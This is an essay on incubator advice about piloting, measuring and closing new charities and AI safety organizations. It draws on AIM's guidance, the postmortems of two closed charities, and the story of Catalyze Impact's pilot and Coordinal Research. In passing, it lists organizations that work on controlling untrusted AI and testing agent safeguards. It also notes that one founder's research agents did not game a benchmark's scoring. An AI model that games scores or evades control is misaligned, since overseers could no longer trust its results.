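# Incubators' advice to new AI safety organizations: run a small pilot, measure it, then scale or close

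## What the incubators advise, and why a cheap test can pay

A charity incubator is a program that helps founders find a co-founder, an idea, training and first funding. Its advice on testing ideas, which comes largely from technology startups, is mostly to try an idea on a small scale and measure the result before either spending heavily on it or closing. Charities arguably need such a rule more than companies do. A company runs out of customers if nobody wants its product, but a charity is funded by donors rather than the people it serves, so it can carry on for years without anyone noticing that its program does little.

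### Ambitious Impact and Catalyze Impact

Much of the advice comes from Ambitious Impact (AIM), an incubator with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. AIM has run the Charity Entrepreneurship program since 2018, and much of its published guidance carries that name. AIM's researchers first look for cheap interventions backed by good evidence, and AIM then recruits people to build charities around them, whereas most incubators ask founders to bring an idea. Founders train for eight weeks, try out several partners and ideas, and pitch to a network of donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), an interview with AIM's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, roughly 85% of participants secure money for their first year.

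Those seed grants average £100,000, according to *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (2025), a public question-and-answer session. Savoie estimated there that about a third of AIM's charities become leaders in their field, compared with roughly a tenth of charities from other founders in the movement. He also conceded that part of the advantage comes from reputation, since some funders prefer an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere.

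Catalyze Impact works in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Before its first program, it announced that it would pilot an incubator "similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's program". Its founder, Alexandra Bos, had reached roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants in AIM's selection process. AIM starts from interventions that its staff have already researched, but Catalyze planned to have some participants bring their own research directions, which a panel of experts would judge. By March 2026 Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations, according to a copy of its program page in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*.

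AIM is not keen on other groups copying its model. It argues in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* that strong founders and money for a charity's second to fifth years are both scarce, and that new incubators often fix neither shortage.

### The advice in order

Founders begin by naming the assumption most likely to make the project fail. For a group that builds a tool for researchers, it may be that researchers will use the tool. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Six Ways Your Charity Startup Might Fail* tells founders to check such beliefs against behavior, because people who say in a survey that they would use a product may not use it. It also tells them to test whether people understand the product before testing whether they use it. The advice to start with the riskiest assumption is standard for startups and now common among AI safety founders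 too. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* describes its five-day AI safety incubator, where founders "pressure-test" their assumptions with the rest of the cohort before they pitch for up to $200,000.

The next step is a pilot, a small, time-limited trial to learn whether a program deserves more money. AIM credits the idea to Eric Ries's book *The Lean Startup*, which urges companies to build a minimum viable product (the simplest version that can test demand) and to change course if nobody wants it. Charity Entrepreneurship's *The importance of being flexible* applies this to charities, advising them to "start small, and only scale-up your intervention if it is successful."

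AIM gives specific advice on designing a pilot. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Five Lessons Learned by Our Charity Entrepreneurs* advises against running several trials at once, because two founders have enough trouble managing one well. It recommends one light randomized controlled trial, in which people are randomly chosen to get the program, over three weaker observational studies. It also advises against hiring during the pilot, because founders might recruit a team leader in India and discover a week later that Vietnam was the better country.

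The longer an idea takes to test, the more evidence it needs beforehand. Charity Entrepreneurship's *The Importance of Evidence* explains that a hunch is enough to justify a one-day test, but six months of work requires stronger evidence. AIM prefers ideas with some suggestive evidence behind them and important questions still open.

Before the pilot starts, founders set a success metric, a measurable result that would justify continuing, because people are good at explaining failure away. Charity Entrepreneurship cites microloans as a cautionary example. When studies found that the loans did not raise incomes, supporters said the real aim was to empower women. When that looked doubtful too, they said it was to smooth out swings in income. To guard against this, AIM advises founders to define success and failure clearly, try to prove the intervention wrong, keep an attractive Plan B, and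 get an outside review. According to reading notes by Shrilaxmi (2025), the same four rules are on page 85 of AIM's handbook for founders.

A kill criterion goes further by setting, in advance, a condition and a date on which a project stops. Annie Duke's book *Quit* (2022) popularized the term and gives the format as "a state and a date", meaning that a team quits if it has not reached X by Y. Product on Purpose's *Kill criteria / Tripwires*, an entry in a catalog of decision methods, traces the evidence for the method to a 1992 experiment. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw used investment role-plays with business-school subjects to compare ways of getting people to stop backing a losing course. Setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if results fell short, was among the most effective. This is decent support for the mechanism but far from evidence that charities with kill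 criteria do more good, and Product on Purpose found no controlled study of Duke's version of the method. The entry also lists ways the method can fail: the condition is too vague to check, the team negotiates it away once it applies, or a precise threshold makes a guess look well-founded.

AIM's blog recommends setting a reevaluation point, a date for reviewing the project without a fixed rule for stopping. Charity Entrepreneurship suggests one every six months or every year. Results fluctuate, and founders who reconsider the project after each bad week will lose heart in work that is worthwhile overall. Kagel was blunter, telling Coefficient Giving that AIM wants an organization to shut down if it misses its benchmarks. She said that about 25% of AIM's charities close within two years and that the figure could be higher. In her view, the real failures are charities that have middling impact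 for too long, because they tie up people and money that a better project could use.

*AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, a funding proposal from Catalyze Impact, plans minimum viable products before a full pilot and sets indicators of success in advance. For instance, at least 30% of the incubated organizations should each raise more than $1 million within a year, and at least three in five participants should find a co-founder with whom they still work four months after the program. These indicators follow Duke's form of a state and a date, but the proposal names no result that would lead Catalyze to stop.

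*Deciding what project/org to start*, a guide by Catalyze's founder that draws on AIM's handbook, does recommend setting limits in advance, but on research time. She started with about 85 ideas and suggests spending a few minutes on each at that stage. She then spent four to six hours on each of the best ten, and another 15 to 20 hours on each of the last three. As in a pilot, an idea gets little investment until it has passed some test, but the guide has no rule for closing an organization that already exists.

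The founders then decide whether to scale, change course or close. The startup version of this advice has reached AI safety founders as the slogan "ship fast, kill fast", which means releasing a rough version to users, keeping what works and dropping the rest. The goal is to learn, and pride in the product matters much less. But users may adopt a tool, or employers a training course, that does nothing to reduce the danger from AI. A failure also seldom shows whether the idea needs adjusting or abandoning.

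The last step is publication, which AIM recommends so that other charities can learn from the mistakes or repeat the successes. Charity Entrepreneurship praises GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda, for publicly defining success before a study and committing to release the results whatever they were. A project that closes can follow the same practice by publishing a postmortem, an account of why it ended and what its founders learned.

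### What a pilot is worth

AIM's handbook, *How to Launch a High Impact Nonprofit* (Charity Entrepreneurship, 2021), puts the chance that even the best charities end up with minor or no impact at over 50%. In its illustration, two founders, John and Alice, get promising results from a small pilot. A large randomized trial then finds no significant effect, and they face a major change of direction or closure. Whether a pilot is worth running depends on how often pilots give wrong results, as this one did.

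In an invented example, scaling a project costs $1 million. Success is worth $4 million, failure is worth nothing, and the chance of success is 20%. Scaling a good project therefore nets $3 million, and scaling a bad one loses $1 million. A pilot costs $0.1 million, and the founders scale the project only if it passes.

| Choice | Calculation, in $ millions | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 |
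| Scale at once | (0.2 × 4) − 1 | −0.20 |
| Perfect pilot | −0.1 + (0.2 × 3) | +0.50 |
| Pilot that passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones | −0.1 + (0.2 × 0.8 × 3) − (0.8 × 0.3 × 1) | +0.14 |
| Pilot that passes 60% of good projects and 50% of bad ones | −0.1 + (0.2 × 0.6 × 3) − (0.8 × 0.5 × 1) | −0.14 |

A perfect pilot turns a bad bet into a good one. So does the 80/30 pilot, even though it rejects a fifth of the good projects and passes almost a third of the bad ones. Scaling breaks even when the chance of success is 25%, and a pass from the 80/30 pilot raises that chance from 20% to 40%. A pass from the 60/50 pilot raises it to only about 23%, so the founders should not scale even then. Running the 60/50 pilot is worse than never starting, less because of its price than because its result cannot change their decision.

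The same figures show why a pilot needs a kill criterion. Founders who run a pilot and then scale regardless of the result lose $0.3 million on average, $0.1 million more than if they had scaled without a pilot. Founders who loosen the criterion after seeing the results make a milder form of the same mistake, because they let a larger share of bad projects pass.

A pilot can also be a mistake when the idea is already strong. If the chance of success is 50%, scaling at once is worth $1 million, and running the 80/30 pilot first lowers that to $0.95 million. On average, catching bad projects saves $0.35 million and wrongly stopping good ones costs $0.30 million, so the pilot's result is worth $0.05 million, half of what the pilot costs.

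Real figures are harder to find, but the proportions in the example are plausible. Charity Entrepreneurship estimates that an average new charity needs about $150,000 for its first year and about $2 million for the following four, so an early test costs little compared with the spending that follows. As for the odds, the handbook quotes David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, who wrote that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously evaluated social programs have small or no effects.

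The pass rates are the weak point of this advice, because nobody tells founders how often their pilot will be wrong. A cheap test is worth running only if it separates good projects from bad ones well enough to change what the founders do next. Published studies do not settle in advance whether a project is good, either. Kagel told Coefficient Giving that a large body of evidence had supported the idea behind Maternal Health Initiative, an AIM charity that closed, but that it proved shaky once the charity collected its own data.

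### AIM closes a program of its own

In June 2026 AIM stopped Founding to Give, an experiment it had launched two years earlier. It incubated for-profit startups whose founders pledged to give effective charities half of what they earned from selling their companies. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas, T.K. and Ambitious Impact, 2026) reports that over two cohorts the program drew more than 3,000 applications, selected 38 founders and launched 24 startups. Jacintha Baas put the direct cost at about £260,000 per cohort, mostly staff and stipends.

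In the program's surveys, participants said they would otherwise have given away roughly 10% of the proceeds of a sale, compared with the 50% that the pledge required. The program probably had a modest effect on whether they founded a company at all, since the median founder saw a 65% to 75% chance of doing so within three years anyway.

AIM said it stopped the program to keep its strategic focus, not because the program had missed a metric. The most promising versions would have taken AIM well outside nonprofit incubation and required different skills and contacts, so it published its lessons and invited others to run an amended version. The financial test had barely begun. Baas estimated that one successful sale would have covered the program's costs, and a reader, Nick Laing, guessed that it would take two to five years to know whether the program had worked.

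## Two AIM charities that closed, and the dispute over quitting too early

Two AIM charities that closed in 2024 published detailed postmortems. The Maternal Health Initiative (MHI) had run a pilot with a numerical target, while the Center for Effective Aid Policy had lobbied governments, which makes progress much harder to measure. Both founding teams could have made a reasonable case for continuing.

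### The Maternal Health Initiative's pilot in Ghana

Sarah Eustis-Guthrie and Ben Williamson founded MHI through AIM's 2022 program. They wanted health workers to discuss contraception with women who had recently given birth, because getting pregnant again within about two years is riskier for mother and child. In the podcast interview *Sarah Eustis-Guthrie on why she shut down her charity* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Eustis-Guthrie said they first expected to prevent an unintended birth for about $50.

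MHI started small, as AIM advises. In April 2023 it trained about 25 nurses and midwives, who remembered the material a month later but counseled women only occasionally. MHI then replaced the general training with two scripted models, tested them at six hospitals, and ran its formal pilot at six hospitals in northern Ghana from September to December 2023.

In the postnatal model, a nurse spent about 20 minutes talking privately with each woman at a checkup in the first six weeks after birth. The other model used the monthly child clinics, where mothers bring babies for weighing and vaccination. Staff gave a group talk in the waiting area, had a brief conversation with each mother during the vaccination, and offered her a referral card. Each model copied a program that had done well in a published trial. In the trial behind the child-clinic model, Dulli and colleagues (2016) found a 15% shift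 in contraceptive use.

MHI's partners surveyed 205 women before the training and a different 226 women six weeks after it. The pilot had no randomized control group, so it could not separate the program's effect from other changes in those months. The founders hoped contraceptive use would rise by about 10 percentage points, a figure they took from a provisional cost-effectiveness analysis. Eustis-Guthrie said that a somewhat smaller rise would have left room to improve the program, so MHI had no kill criterion.

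The closure announcement by the Maternal Health Initiative gives these results:

| Measure | Postnatal checkups, before | Postnatal checkups, after | Child clinics, before | Child clinics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had one-to-one counseling | 18.0% | 39.6% | 28.1% | 55.8% |
| Used modern contraception, asked on the day | 2.0% | 5.0% (p = 0.446) | 15.2% | 14.2% (p = 0.821) |
| Used modern contraception, asked by phone two weeks later | 0% of 50 women | 22.0% of 41 women (p < 0.001) | 15.4% of 52 women | 13.6% of 59 women (p = 0.794) |

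With a p-value of 0.446, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 2% and 5% about 45% of the time. A commenter pointed out that small samples can miss a real effect and asked for confidence intervals. The published percentages imply a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +8 points for the postnatal checkups and −10 to +8 points for the child clinics. Women at the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so the true intervals are wider, but the same-day surveys still give little support for a 10-point rise.

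The program was mostly not carried out. The share of women who received counseling at postnatal checkups rose by only about 22 percentage points, so nearly half of those extra women would have had to start using contraception to produce a 10-point rise in use. Eustis-Guthrie said that counseling took hold at one of the three postnatal hospitals and barely happened at the other two. Nurses had little reason to persist, since most conversations changed nothing. Even the counseling figures may be too high. At one child clinic, surveys of staff and mothers indicated that MHI's materials were in use, but the founders attended and saw that they were not.

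MHI had added the phone survey on local advice, because many women consult their husbands before choosing a method, and a survey at the hospital door would miss those who chose one later. The 22% in the postnatal arm was nine of the 41 women who answered, from an original group of 106. Women who had taken up contraception may have been more willing to answer. But even if none of the other 65 had started a method, the rate would be 8.5%, not far short of the target. At the one hospital where counseling took hold, use rose by more than 10 percentage points, though the sample there was too small to trust.

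The founders concluded that the child-clinic model had not worked and that the postnatal model might have come close to the target or passed it. They could have dropped the clinics, fixed the postnatal counseling and tried again.

### Why MHI closed anyway

They closed because they stopped believing in their target, contraceptive use. It was a proxy measure, an easily measured stand-in for the result that mattered, which was fewer unwanted and closely spaced pregnancies. In the postnatal arm, 96% of the women surveyed before the training and 98% of those surveyed after it said they were abstinent. At the child clinics, the figures were 68% and 82%. Nearly all were breastfeeding, which suppresses ovulation. If 100 such women start using contraception, about two gain any immediate protection, and the others benefit only if they are still using it when they resume sex and become fertile.

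Some experts distrust what women tell surveyors about abstinence, and Eustis-Guthrie put more weight on breastfeeding. The World Health Organization counts breastfeeding as contraception only under strict conditions, such as giving the baby no other food or water. In studies she found of women who did not meet those conditions but whose periods had not returned, the protection averaged about 94%. Household surveys from 39 countries suggest that new mothers remain very unlikely to conceive for more than 14 months on average.

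The founders also looked for studies of similar programs that had counted pregnancies as well as contraceptive use, and found three. Rohr and colleagues (2024) and Coulibaly and colleagues (2021) found no effect, and Guo and colleagues (2022) found a 0.7% fall in closely spaced pregnancies. MHI said that firm conclusions would need more research, but judged that even a 10-point rise would leave the program well below the level that would justify scaling it.

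MHI's founders changed their success criterion after seeing the results, which AIM warns against, but they chose a stricter one and lost their jobs as a result, so self-deception is an unlikely explanation. Their original target depended on a model in which contraception prevents as many pregnancies just after a birth as at any other time. Because that assumption was wrong, a program could reach the target and still do little good. Founders who choose a proxy measure should therefore also write down the assumption that connects it to their real goal, and test that assumption first if doing so is easy. Coulibaly's study came out a year before MHI began. The founders might have found it if they had searched in 2022, although the paper reports its result on pregnancies in a single line.

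Kagel told Coefficient Giving that she separates failures of the idea from failures of execution, and she counts MHI as a failure of the idea. Its execution was also poor, but better execution would only have increased contraceptive use among women who were unlikely to conceive.

The founders considered changing course. They had picked Ghana partly because its relatively strong health system might one day adopt the program nationally, but that strength also meant other health work there would probably do less good than in a poorer country. Several organizations were already running the family planning programs the founders still found promising, and one founder no longer wanted to work in the field. They decided to close at the end of January 2024, about a year and a half after starting, and gave the remaining money to other organizations.

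### The founders' lessons and the case for reevaluation points

MHI's founders wished they had tested one model instead of two. They had run both because they could not decide between them and feared that a single model would fail. Their experience supports AIM's advice against running several trials at once, because each arm had only about 100 women per survey and the founders had to divide their attention between two sets of staff and materials.

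They also regretted using desk research to settle questions that fieldwork would have answered faster. They reckoned that an extra $5,000 of monitoring, though it looks expensive to a new charity, pays for itself if it saves more than two weeks of work at an organization with two or more staff. Eustis-Guthrie added that she had worried about fundraising while MHI still had enough money for a year and a half, when the urgent question was whether the program worked.

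She is also enthusiastic about reevaluation points. In autumn 2022 both founders already had doubts. On their first visit to Accra they had noticed billboards for family planning and pharmacies that sold contraceptives, and wondered how much need there was. They decided that only running a real program could answer the question, and agreed to revisit it in a year. Until then they could note each new worry in a document and get on with the work. When the pilot results arrived, they reviewed their list of doubts, which led them to the studies of pregnancy rates.

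A kill criterion based on contraceptive use would have served MHI worse than the review did, because the decision would have depended on how much to trust 41 phone calls. The review let the founders ask whether contraceptive use was the right measure. But a review depends on founders who are willing to act on bad news. Eustis-Guthrie said someone from a very large charity told her it held no such reviews, and she suspects that funders rarely pay for the time they take.

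### The Center for Effective Aid Policy

The Center for Effective Aid Policy (CEAP) lobbied governments to spend foreign aid on programs that achieve more per dollar. Its founders, Mathias Bonde and Jacob Wood, left AIM's program in October 2022. They started with $160,000 according to CEAP's closure post, but Charity Entrepreneurship's *Center for Effective Aid Policy*, a profile on AIM's website, lists the seed grant as $170,000. CEAP operated until May 2024.

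CEAP presented to the UK Treasury, moderated a debate between Danish members of parliament, and in its best month held meetings in three countries' parliaments. A little over a year into its work, two Dutch parties said in their election programs that they intended to give a larger share of aid to the least developed countries. Bonde called this the charity's first intermediate success.

But meetings kept ending without a next step. Many officials doubted that programs backed by randomized trials were the best use of aid, and those who thought they were had little freedom to act. Multi-year commitments tie up much of an aid budget, and hundreds of charities compete for the rest. Bonde also criticized CEAP itself, writing that its briefs were underdeveloped, that neither founder had worked in development, and that he had put off writing emails because he had lost motivation. His co-founder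 had left after becoming a father.

The post mentions no threshold that CEAP missed. Bonde wrote that he had lost conviction, and that this was "not necessarily an indicator of any objective facts having changed." He could not rule out that he had given up too quickly, and thought five to eight years of sustained effort might have led to a different result. CEAP's political adviser in the Netherlands believed more time and better work could have gotten language on cost-effectiveness into the Dutch coalition agreement.

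### The charge that founders quit too early

*Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, posted anonymously on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2024, was prompted by the warm reception for CEAP's closure. The author took no position on whether CEAP should have closed, but worried that so much praise would teach founders to treat early setbacks as a reason to quit. A project with a 20% chance of success can be worth pursuing if success would be transformative, and most such projects will look like failures early on. The author thought this risk was greatest in fields like aid policy and AI safety, where expertise and relationships take years to build. In terms of the earlier worked example, an early test in these fields would reject many good projects.

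One commenter supported this with the examples of Apple, which came close to bankruptcy in the 1990s, and Google, whose founders once tried and failed to sell the company for $1 million. The commenter had also nearly abandoned their own charity four or five times and had gone into credit card debt to keep it running. It was now treating four to five times as many people as a year earlier. These cases show that a project can recover from a very bad period, but not how often this happens, because companies that went bankrupt after a similar period don't appear on a list of the world's most valuable firms.

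Joey Savoie, then AIM's chief executive, replied that even AIM's founders usually make the opposite mistake and keep weak projects going. He thought the decision should depend on what else a project's money and people could do, rather than on whether the project could still work. In a cohort of six charities, he expected that closing the bottom two after two years and moving their staff and funding to the top two would do far more good. That implies closing about 33%, which he said was roughly double AIM's rate at the time and far above the rate among charities in general.

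The comparison with charities in general is fair. A commenter in Gulu, in northern Uganda, could not name one of the hundreds of organizations there that had closed in ten years because it thought it was doing too little good. A governance consultant who had worked with more than 50 teams had recommended closing an organization or program about a dozen times and could recall only one client who took the advice seriously.

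Savoie's rule depends on someone being able to identify the bottom two after two years, which the critic doubted. If a cohort contains four charities that deliver health services and two that lobby governments, the lobbyists may well come last then only because their results take longer. Ranking them against other lobbying groups of the same age would be fairer. Another commenter similarly suggested that funders set milestones and compare each policy group with the early record of groups that later succeeded.

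Closing a weaker charity may not free its funding for better ones, either. One commenter noted that a grant from a foundation outside effective altruism would not otherwise have gone to AIM's best charities, so a weaker charity that can win one might be right to continue. Savoie agreed in principle, but said that the charities that attract outside money tend to be those already doing well. The commenter had also pointed out that outside funders often want to see three or four years of operation. If so, a charity that closes after two years can't find out whether they would fund it. AIM has since tried to cover part of that period with a partnership worth $500,000 a year for three years, which supports its charities between 12 and 36 months after launch, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Report & Audited Financial Statements 31 March 2025*.

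The reallocation argument is stronger for money than for people, because it is harder to show that the people move to better work. Savoie guessed that about 75% of founders who close a charity go on to work that most people would regard as very high impact, often at another AIM charity or an organization such as GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The critic answered that those jobs attract excellent applicants anyway. If a former founder takes a job that someone almost as good would have filled, the gain is only the difference between the two, while the charity they left has lost its director.

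For the same reason, founders and funders can reasonably want different things. A funder with six charities does well to back the most successful ones, while a founder who still believes in a project may do more good by changing its program and looking for other donors. Eustis-Guthrie gave the example of New Incentives, which began with cash payments in Nigeria meant to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. It switched to payments for childhood vaccination, did well in a randomized trial, and by her account now has more than 3,000 staff.

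The governance consultant argued that a charity's board should decide whether to close it, and that founders should have less control over the decision. This argument fits CEAP's case better than any other in the thread. Bonde was running the charity without his co-founder and was discouraged, so he was badly placed to judge whether the project was hopeless or he was exhausted. A board could have looked for a new director before closing the charity, though it might not have found one.

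### How many AIM charities close

AIM's figures on how its charities are doing have changed over time. Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) estimated that 40% of its charities matched or beat the strongest in their fields, 40% were in a steady state, and 20% had closed or might close. AIM had launched 23 charities by then, and it counted all those in their first year as steady.

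Several readers found this too good to believe. The charities were young and small, and the post was also an advertisement for AIM's next program. One reader expected closer to 5% to be outstanding and asked whether the measurement was circular, since AIM chooses ideas its research rates highly and may then use that research to rate the results. Savoie accepted the concern and said the best answer was evaluation by outsiders such as GiveWell. He also argued that it is easier to become a leader among charities than among startups because few charities compete purely on impact.

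By March 2025, nine of AIM's charities, almost 20% of those it had launched, had received money from GiveWell. This is decent outside evidence that AIM produces some strong charities, but the share is only about half of the 40% AIM had claimed. The comparison is rough, because GiveWell does not fund work on animals and a grant does not mean that a charity leads its field. Savoie's own estimate in Ambitious Impact's 2025 question-and-answer session was also below 40%, at about a third.

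AIM's closure rate has risen. The 20% figure from 2023 included charities that might close at any time in the future, and Savoie's remark in 2024 implied a rate of about one in six. Kagel's figure of about 25%, from July 2026, covers only the first two years. AIM has moved toward the rate Savoie wanted, but a closure rate cannot show whether the right charities are closing.

In April 2026, Ambitious Impact's *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program* (2026) invited people who had spent years in or around government aid agencies to found a new charity with the same aim as CEAP. AIM had concluded from CEAP's postmortem that outsiders without contacts in those agencies found it extremely hard to persuade anyone. Bonde did not decide whether the idea or the execution was at fault, and thought it could have been "anything from all execution to a good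 deal of both." AIM now tells applicants to expect long feedback loops and uncertain results. If the new charity succeeds, AIM will have been right to keep the idea, but that will not prove that Bonde quit too early, because the new founder will start with contacts he never had.

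## Catalyze's pilot program and the closure of Coordinal Research

Founders in AI safety have no measure as close to their goal as the number of women using contraception, which the Maternal Health Initiative could count. This makes their organizations hard to judge, and an incubator in the field has to judge itself by those organizations. Catalyze Impact ran its first program, a pilot, in the winter of 2024/25. Ronak Mehta, one of the founders in the program, published a postmortem of his organization, Coordinal Research, in 2026.

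### The first cohort

In 2023 Catalyze Impact asked donors for $635,000 to run a three-month program for up to 20 people, with two months in London. It said $260,000 would cover a reduced version. Ryan Kidd, an unpaid adviser to Catalyze who co-directs MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, gave $15,000. He recommended running a minimal program first to find out how good the founders were and whether funders would back them.

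Catalyze then tried out parts of the program cheaply. It coached founders, ran a one-week design sprint with a new organization and held events where founders could meet. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, half of what it had called the minimum, and went ahead with an adjusted version. More than 200 people applied, according to a hiring announcement by Catalyze Impact (2025). The program ran from November 2024 to February 2025, first online and then in London. Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven participating organizations as follows:

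| Organization | Plan | Money sought |
|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for employees of leading AI companies who want to introduce safety practices there | $264,000 for six months |
| Aintelope | Simulated agents with safety mechanisms modeled on biology | 475,000 for a year (no currency given) |
| Anchor Research | Tests of whether AI agents stay safe when they run for days or weeks | $50,000–200,000 |
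| Live Theory | Research methods and tools that AI adapts to each context | $100,000–500,000 |
| Luthien | Software that keeps untrusted AI systems under control in everyday use | $500,000 |
| Lyra Research (Ronak Mehta) | AI agents that automate safety research | $100,000 for six months |
| More Light | Legal and security help for insiders who speak up about AI companies | About $700,000 for a year |
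| Netholabs | Brain recordings in mice, as a step toward simulating whole brains | An investment round of unstated size |
| Unnamed startup (Jacques Thibodeau) | Infrastructure and agents that automate safety research | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | A box for AI hardware that detects tampering | Up to $2 million |
| Wiser Human | Threat models, and tests of safeguards on AI agents | $400,000 |

Money raised is probably the only result that allows a comparison between a charity for whistleblowers and a laboratory that records mouse brains. Catalyze also did not create all eleven organizations it helped, since some already existed. TamperSec's founder had worked on it full-time since September 2024 with help from three other backers, and Netholabs was planning its third animal research facility.

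Catalyze had set six targets in advance, much as AIM advises. Catalyze Impact's 2025 closing report for donors gives no figure for any of them, although two were not yet due. To meet the fundraising target, four of the eleven organizations would have had to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Of the three that Catalyze highlighted as promising, Luthien had raised nearly $190,000, Coordinal $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000.

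The report instead gives participants' own ratings. On average, they estimated that the program had sped up their progress as founders by about 11 months. After the online phase, 66% said the time had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said so after the London phase.

Low ratings would have been a good reason to stop, since people who gave up months of work to attend can judge whether it was worth their time. High ratings are weaker evidence because participants had to imagine the year they would have had without Catalyze, and they were rating an organization that was introducing them to funders. Catalyze wrote in its hiring announcement that the program had either enabled participants to found their organization or sped them up by an average of 11 months. It is unclear how this average accounts for people who would never have started. Starting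 sooner also doesn't mean that a project does any good. Mehta may well have been right when he said in the closing report that he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze, but Coordinal closed within about a year.

Catalyze could learn more by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected and counting how many founded and funded an organization anyway. It had planned to run several programs a year from 2026, but switched to supporting founders individually. In March 2026 its total was about 15 organizations, only around four more than in the first cohort.

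### Coordinal Research

Mehta wanted to build a platform that would do AI safety research on its own. A researcher would type a request, such as repeating a paper's experiment with one change. AI agents would then write the code, run the experiment and return a report and a record of what they had done. He expected AI to speed up research whatever he did, and wanted safety work to benefit first.

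He had left a job as a machine-learning engineer to join Catalyze's program. He worked under the name Lyra Research and aimed to have his agents replicate a complex recent paper within three months, without its original code. His first partnership in the program ended in January 2025, and he teamed up with Thibodeau. They spent much of the next few months applying for grants but won none.

In April, a funder who had rejected both founders when they pitched at Catalyze gave Coordinal $125,000 in exchange for a promise of shares later. A contact at a co-working space had reintroduced them, and Mehta had spent about three hours on a single email. Catalyze counted $110,000 for Coordinal as money raised through members of its funding network, which is true but overstates how much the program's own pitch session contributed.

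The two founders then gave workshops for MATS, built separate prototypes, joined a startup accelerator and worked on a product for supervising AI agents, all at once. They parted in October 2025, but their partnership had lasted long enough to count as a success under Catalyze's four-month target for co-founders. Mehta began working with another co-founder in November, and that partnership ended in late January 2026.

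Working alone, he made a final push on two fronts, a demonstration of what his agents could do and an app that anyone could use. For the demonstration he chose RE-Bench, a test from METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems. It has seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a training script run faster. Each score measures progress from the code supplied at the start toward a strong reference solution:

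score = (result − starting point) / (reference solution − starting point)

An agent that improves nothing scores 0, and one that matches the reference solution scores 1. Mehta raised his system's average score from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, using about $30,000 of compute. He reported that six of the seven tasks reliably gave real results, without the agents gaming the scoring, and that the system was well ahead of the reference on three.

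The average probably overstates how well the system would do on new research. Mehta left out outliers, a few very high scores can lift the mean, and he tuned the system on the same seven tasks over about 17 full runs. The result was still impressive for one person using Claude Sonnet 4, which was by then nine months old.

In mid-February Mehta showed the app to a friend, who could not work out how to use it because it had too many settings and didn't make clear how much to ask of it at once. About a year earlier, a funder who saw a prototype had told him to make the interface much better.

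Mehta was burned out and decided to do no more unless someone paid for it. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, was interested in a budget for automating the replication of research. Mehta proposed $1 million for a year, including three engineers or researchers and $250,000 of compute. Coefficient Giving declined in April, saying he had too little research experience. The company is dormant, and he has not ruled out reviving it.

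### Lessons that support the advice

Much of the postmortem resembles the advice incubators give. Mehta wrote that he had built for himself and rarely thought anything was ready to show. He wished he had set sharper milestones and pursued results that outsiders could understand, such as the RE-Bench scores, six to ten months earlier. That was feasible, since Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, a month after the investment.

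He had started with a good milestone, which was to replicate the paper within three months. But nothing depended on whether he reached it, and the postmortem does not mention it again. A kill criterion based on that milestone would have forced a decision around mid-2025, before the accelerator and both later co-founder splits.

He disagrees with the incubators about co-founders. They put great effort into matching people, but he suspects that the rule "you need a cofounder" partly serves to protect funders, and he thinks he should have ended both partnerships sooner or worked alone from the start. Working alone may not have been better, since by his own account he ended up running the organization, doing the research engineering and maintaining the cloud systems, which he called three jobs.

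### Grants too small to test anything

Mehta objects to the usual advice mainly because a grant too small for the work may do net harm, by keeping founders going without paying for what they set out to do. More than half of the $125,000 went to compute and contractors. The remainder, less than $62,500, would have paid two people about $5,200 a month each for six months in one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

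The cost of a pilot also includes the founder's unpaid time. Mehta worked for long stretches without pay, and the salary he gave up probably exceeded the whole investment. A funder who sees a pilot as a cheap $125,000 experiment may be overlooking most of its cost.

His own figures weaken the objection, though. The compute for the RE-Bench results cost about a quarter of the investment. The full cost was higher because that month's work drew on a year of earlier building, but $125,000 was probably enough to test whether the agents could do research, even if it was far too little to build the platform. Mehta thinks he was too frugal at first and should have spent the money on those experiments and ignored the platform. A founder with a small grant can work out which result would persuade a larger funder and spend the money on getting that result first.

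This advice only works if funders decide based on results. Coefficient Giving objected to Mehta's experience, which a better pilot would not have changed. He also described six-month grant cycles with no contact in between, while he spent $5,000 a month of his savings. One cycle cost him $30,000, as much as the compute for RE-Bench.

Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network* makes the opposite case to donors, that around $50,000 to $300,000 can launch an ambitious organization. That may be enough for Anchor Research, which wanted a few more researchers and longer experiments. But at least six of the eleven organizations in Catalyze's first cohort sought more than $300,000.

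GovAI's newer *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) program addresses several of Mehta's complaints. It offers people who want to start something new a one-year salaried position at an AI governance research organization, along with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. GovAI aims to decide within six weeks of a first conversation. The seed funding is only slightly more than Coordinal received, but because the position is salaried, the founder does not have to live on it.

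AI companies also kept building the same tools as Coordinal, a problem that more money would not have solved. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, made Mehta's early software redundant and later gained features much like those of another tool he had written. Newer models soon matched or beat his RE-Bench scores.

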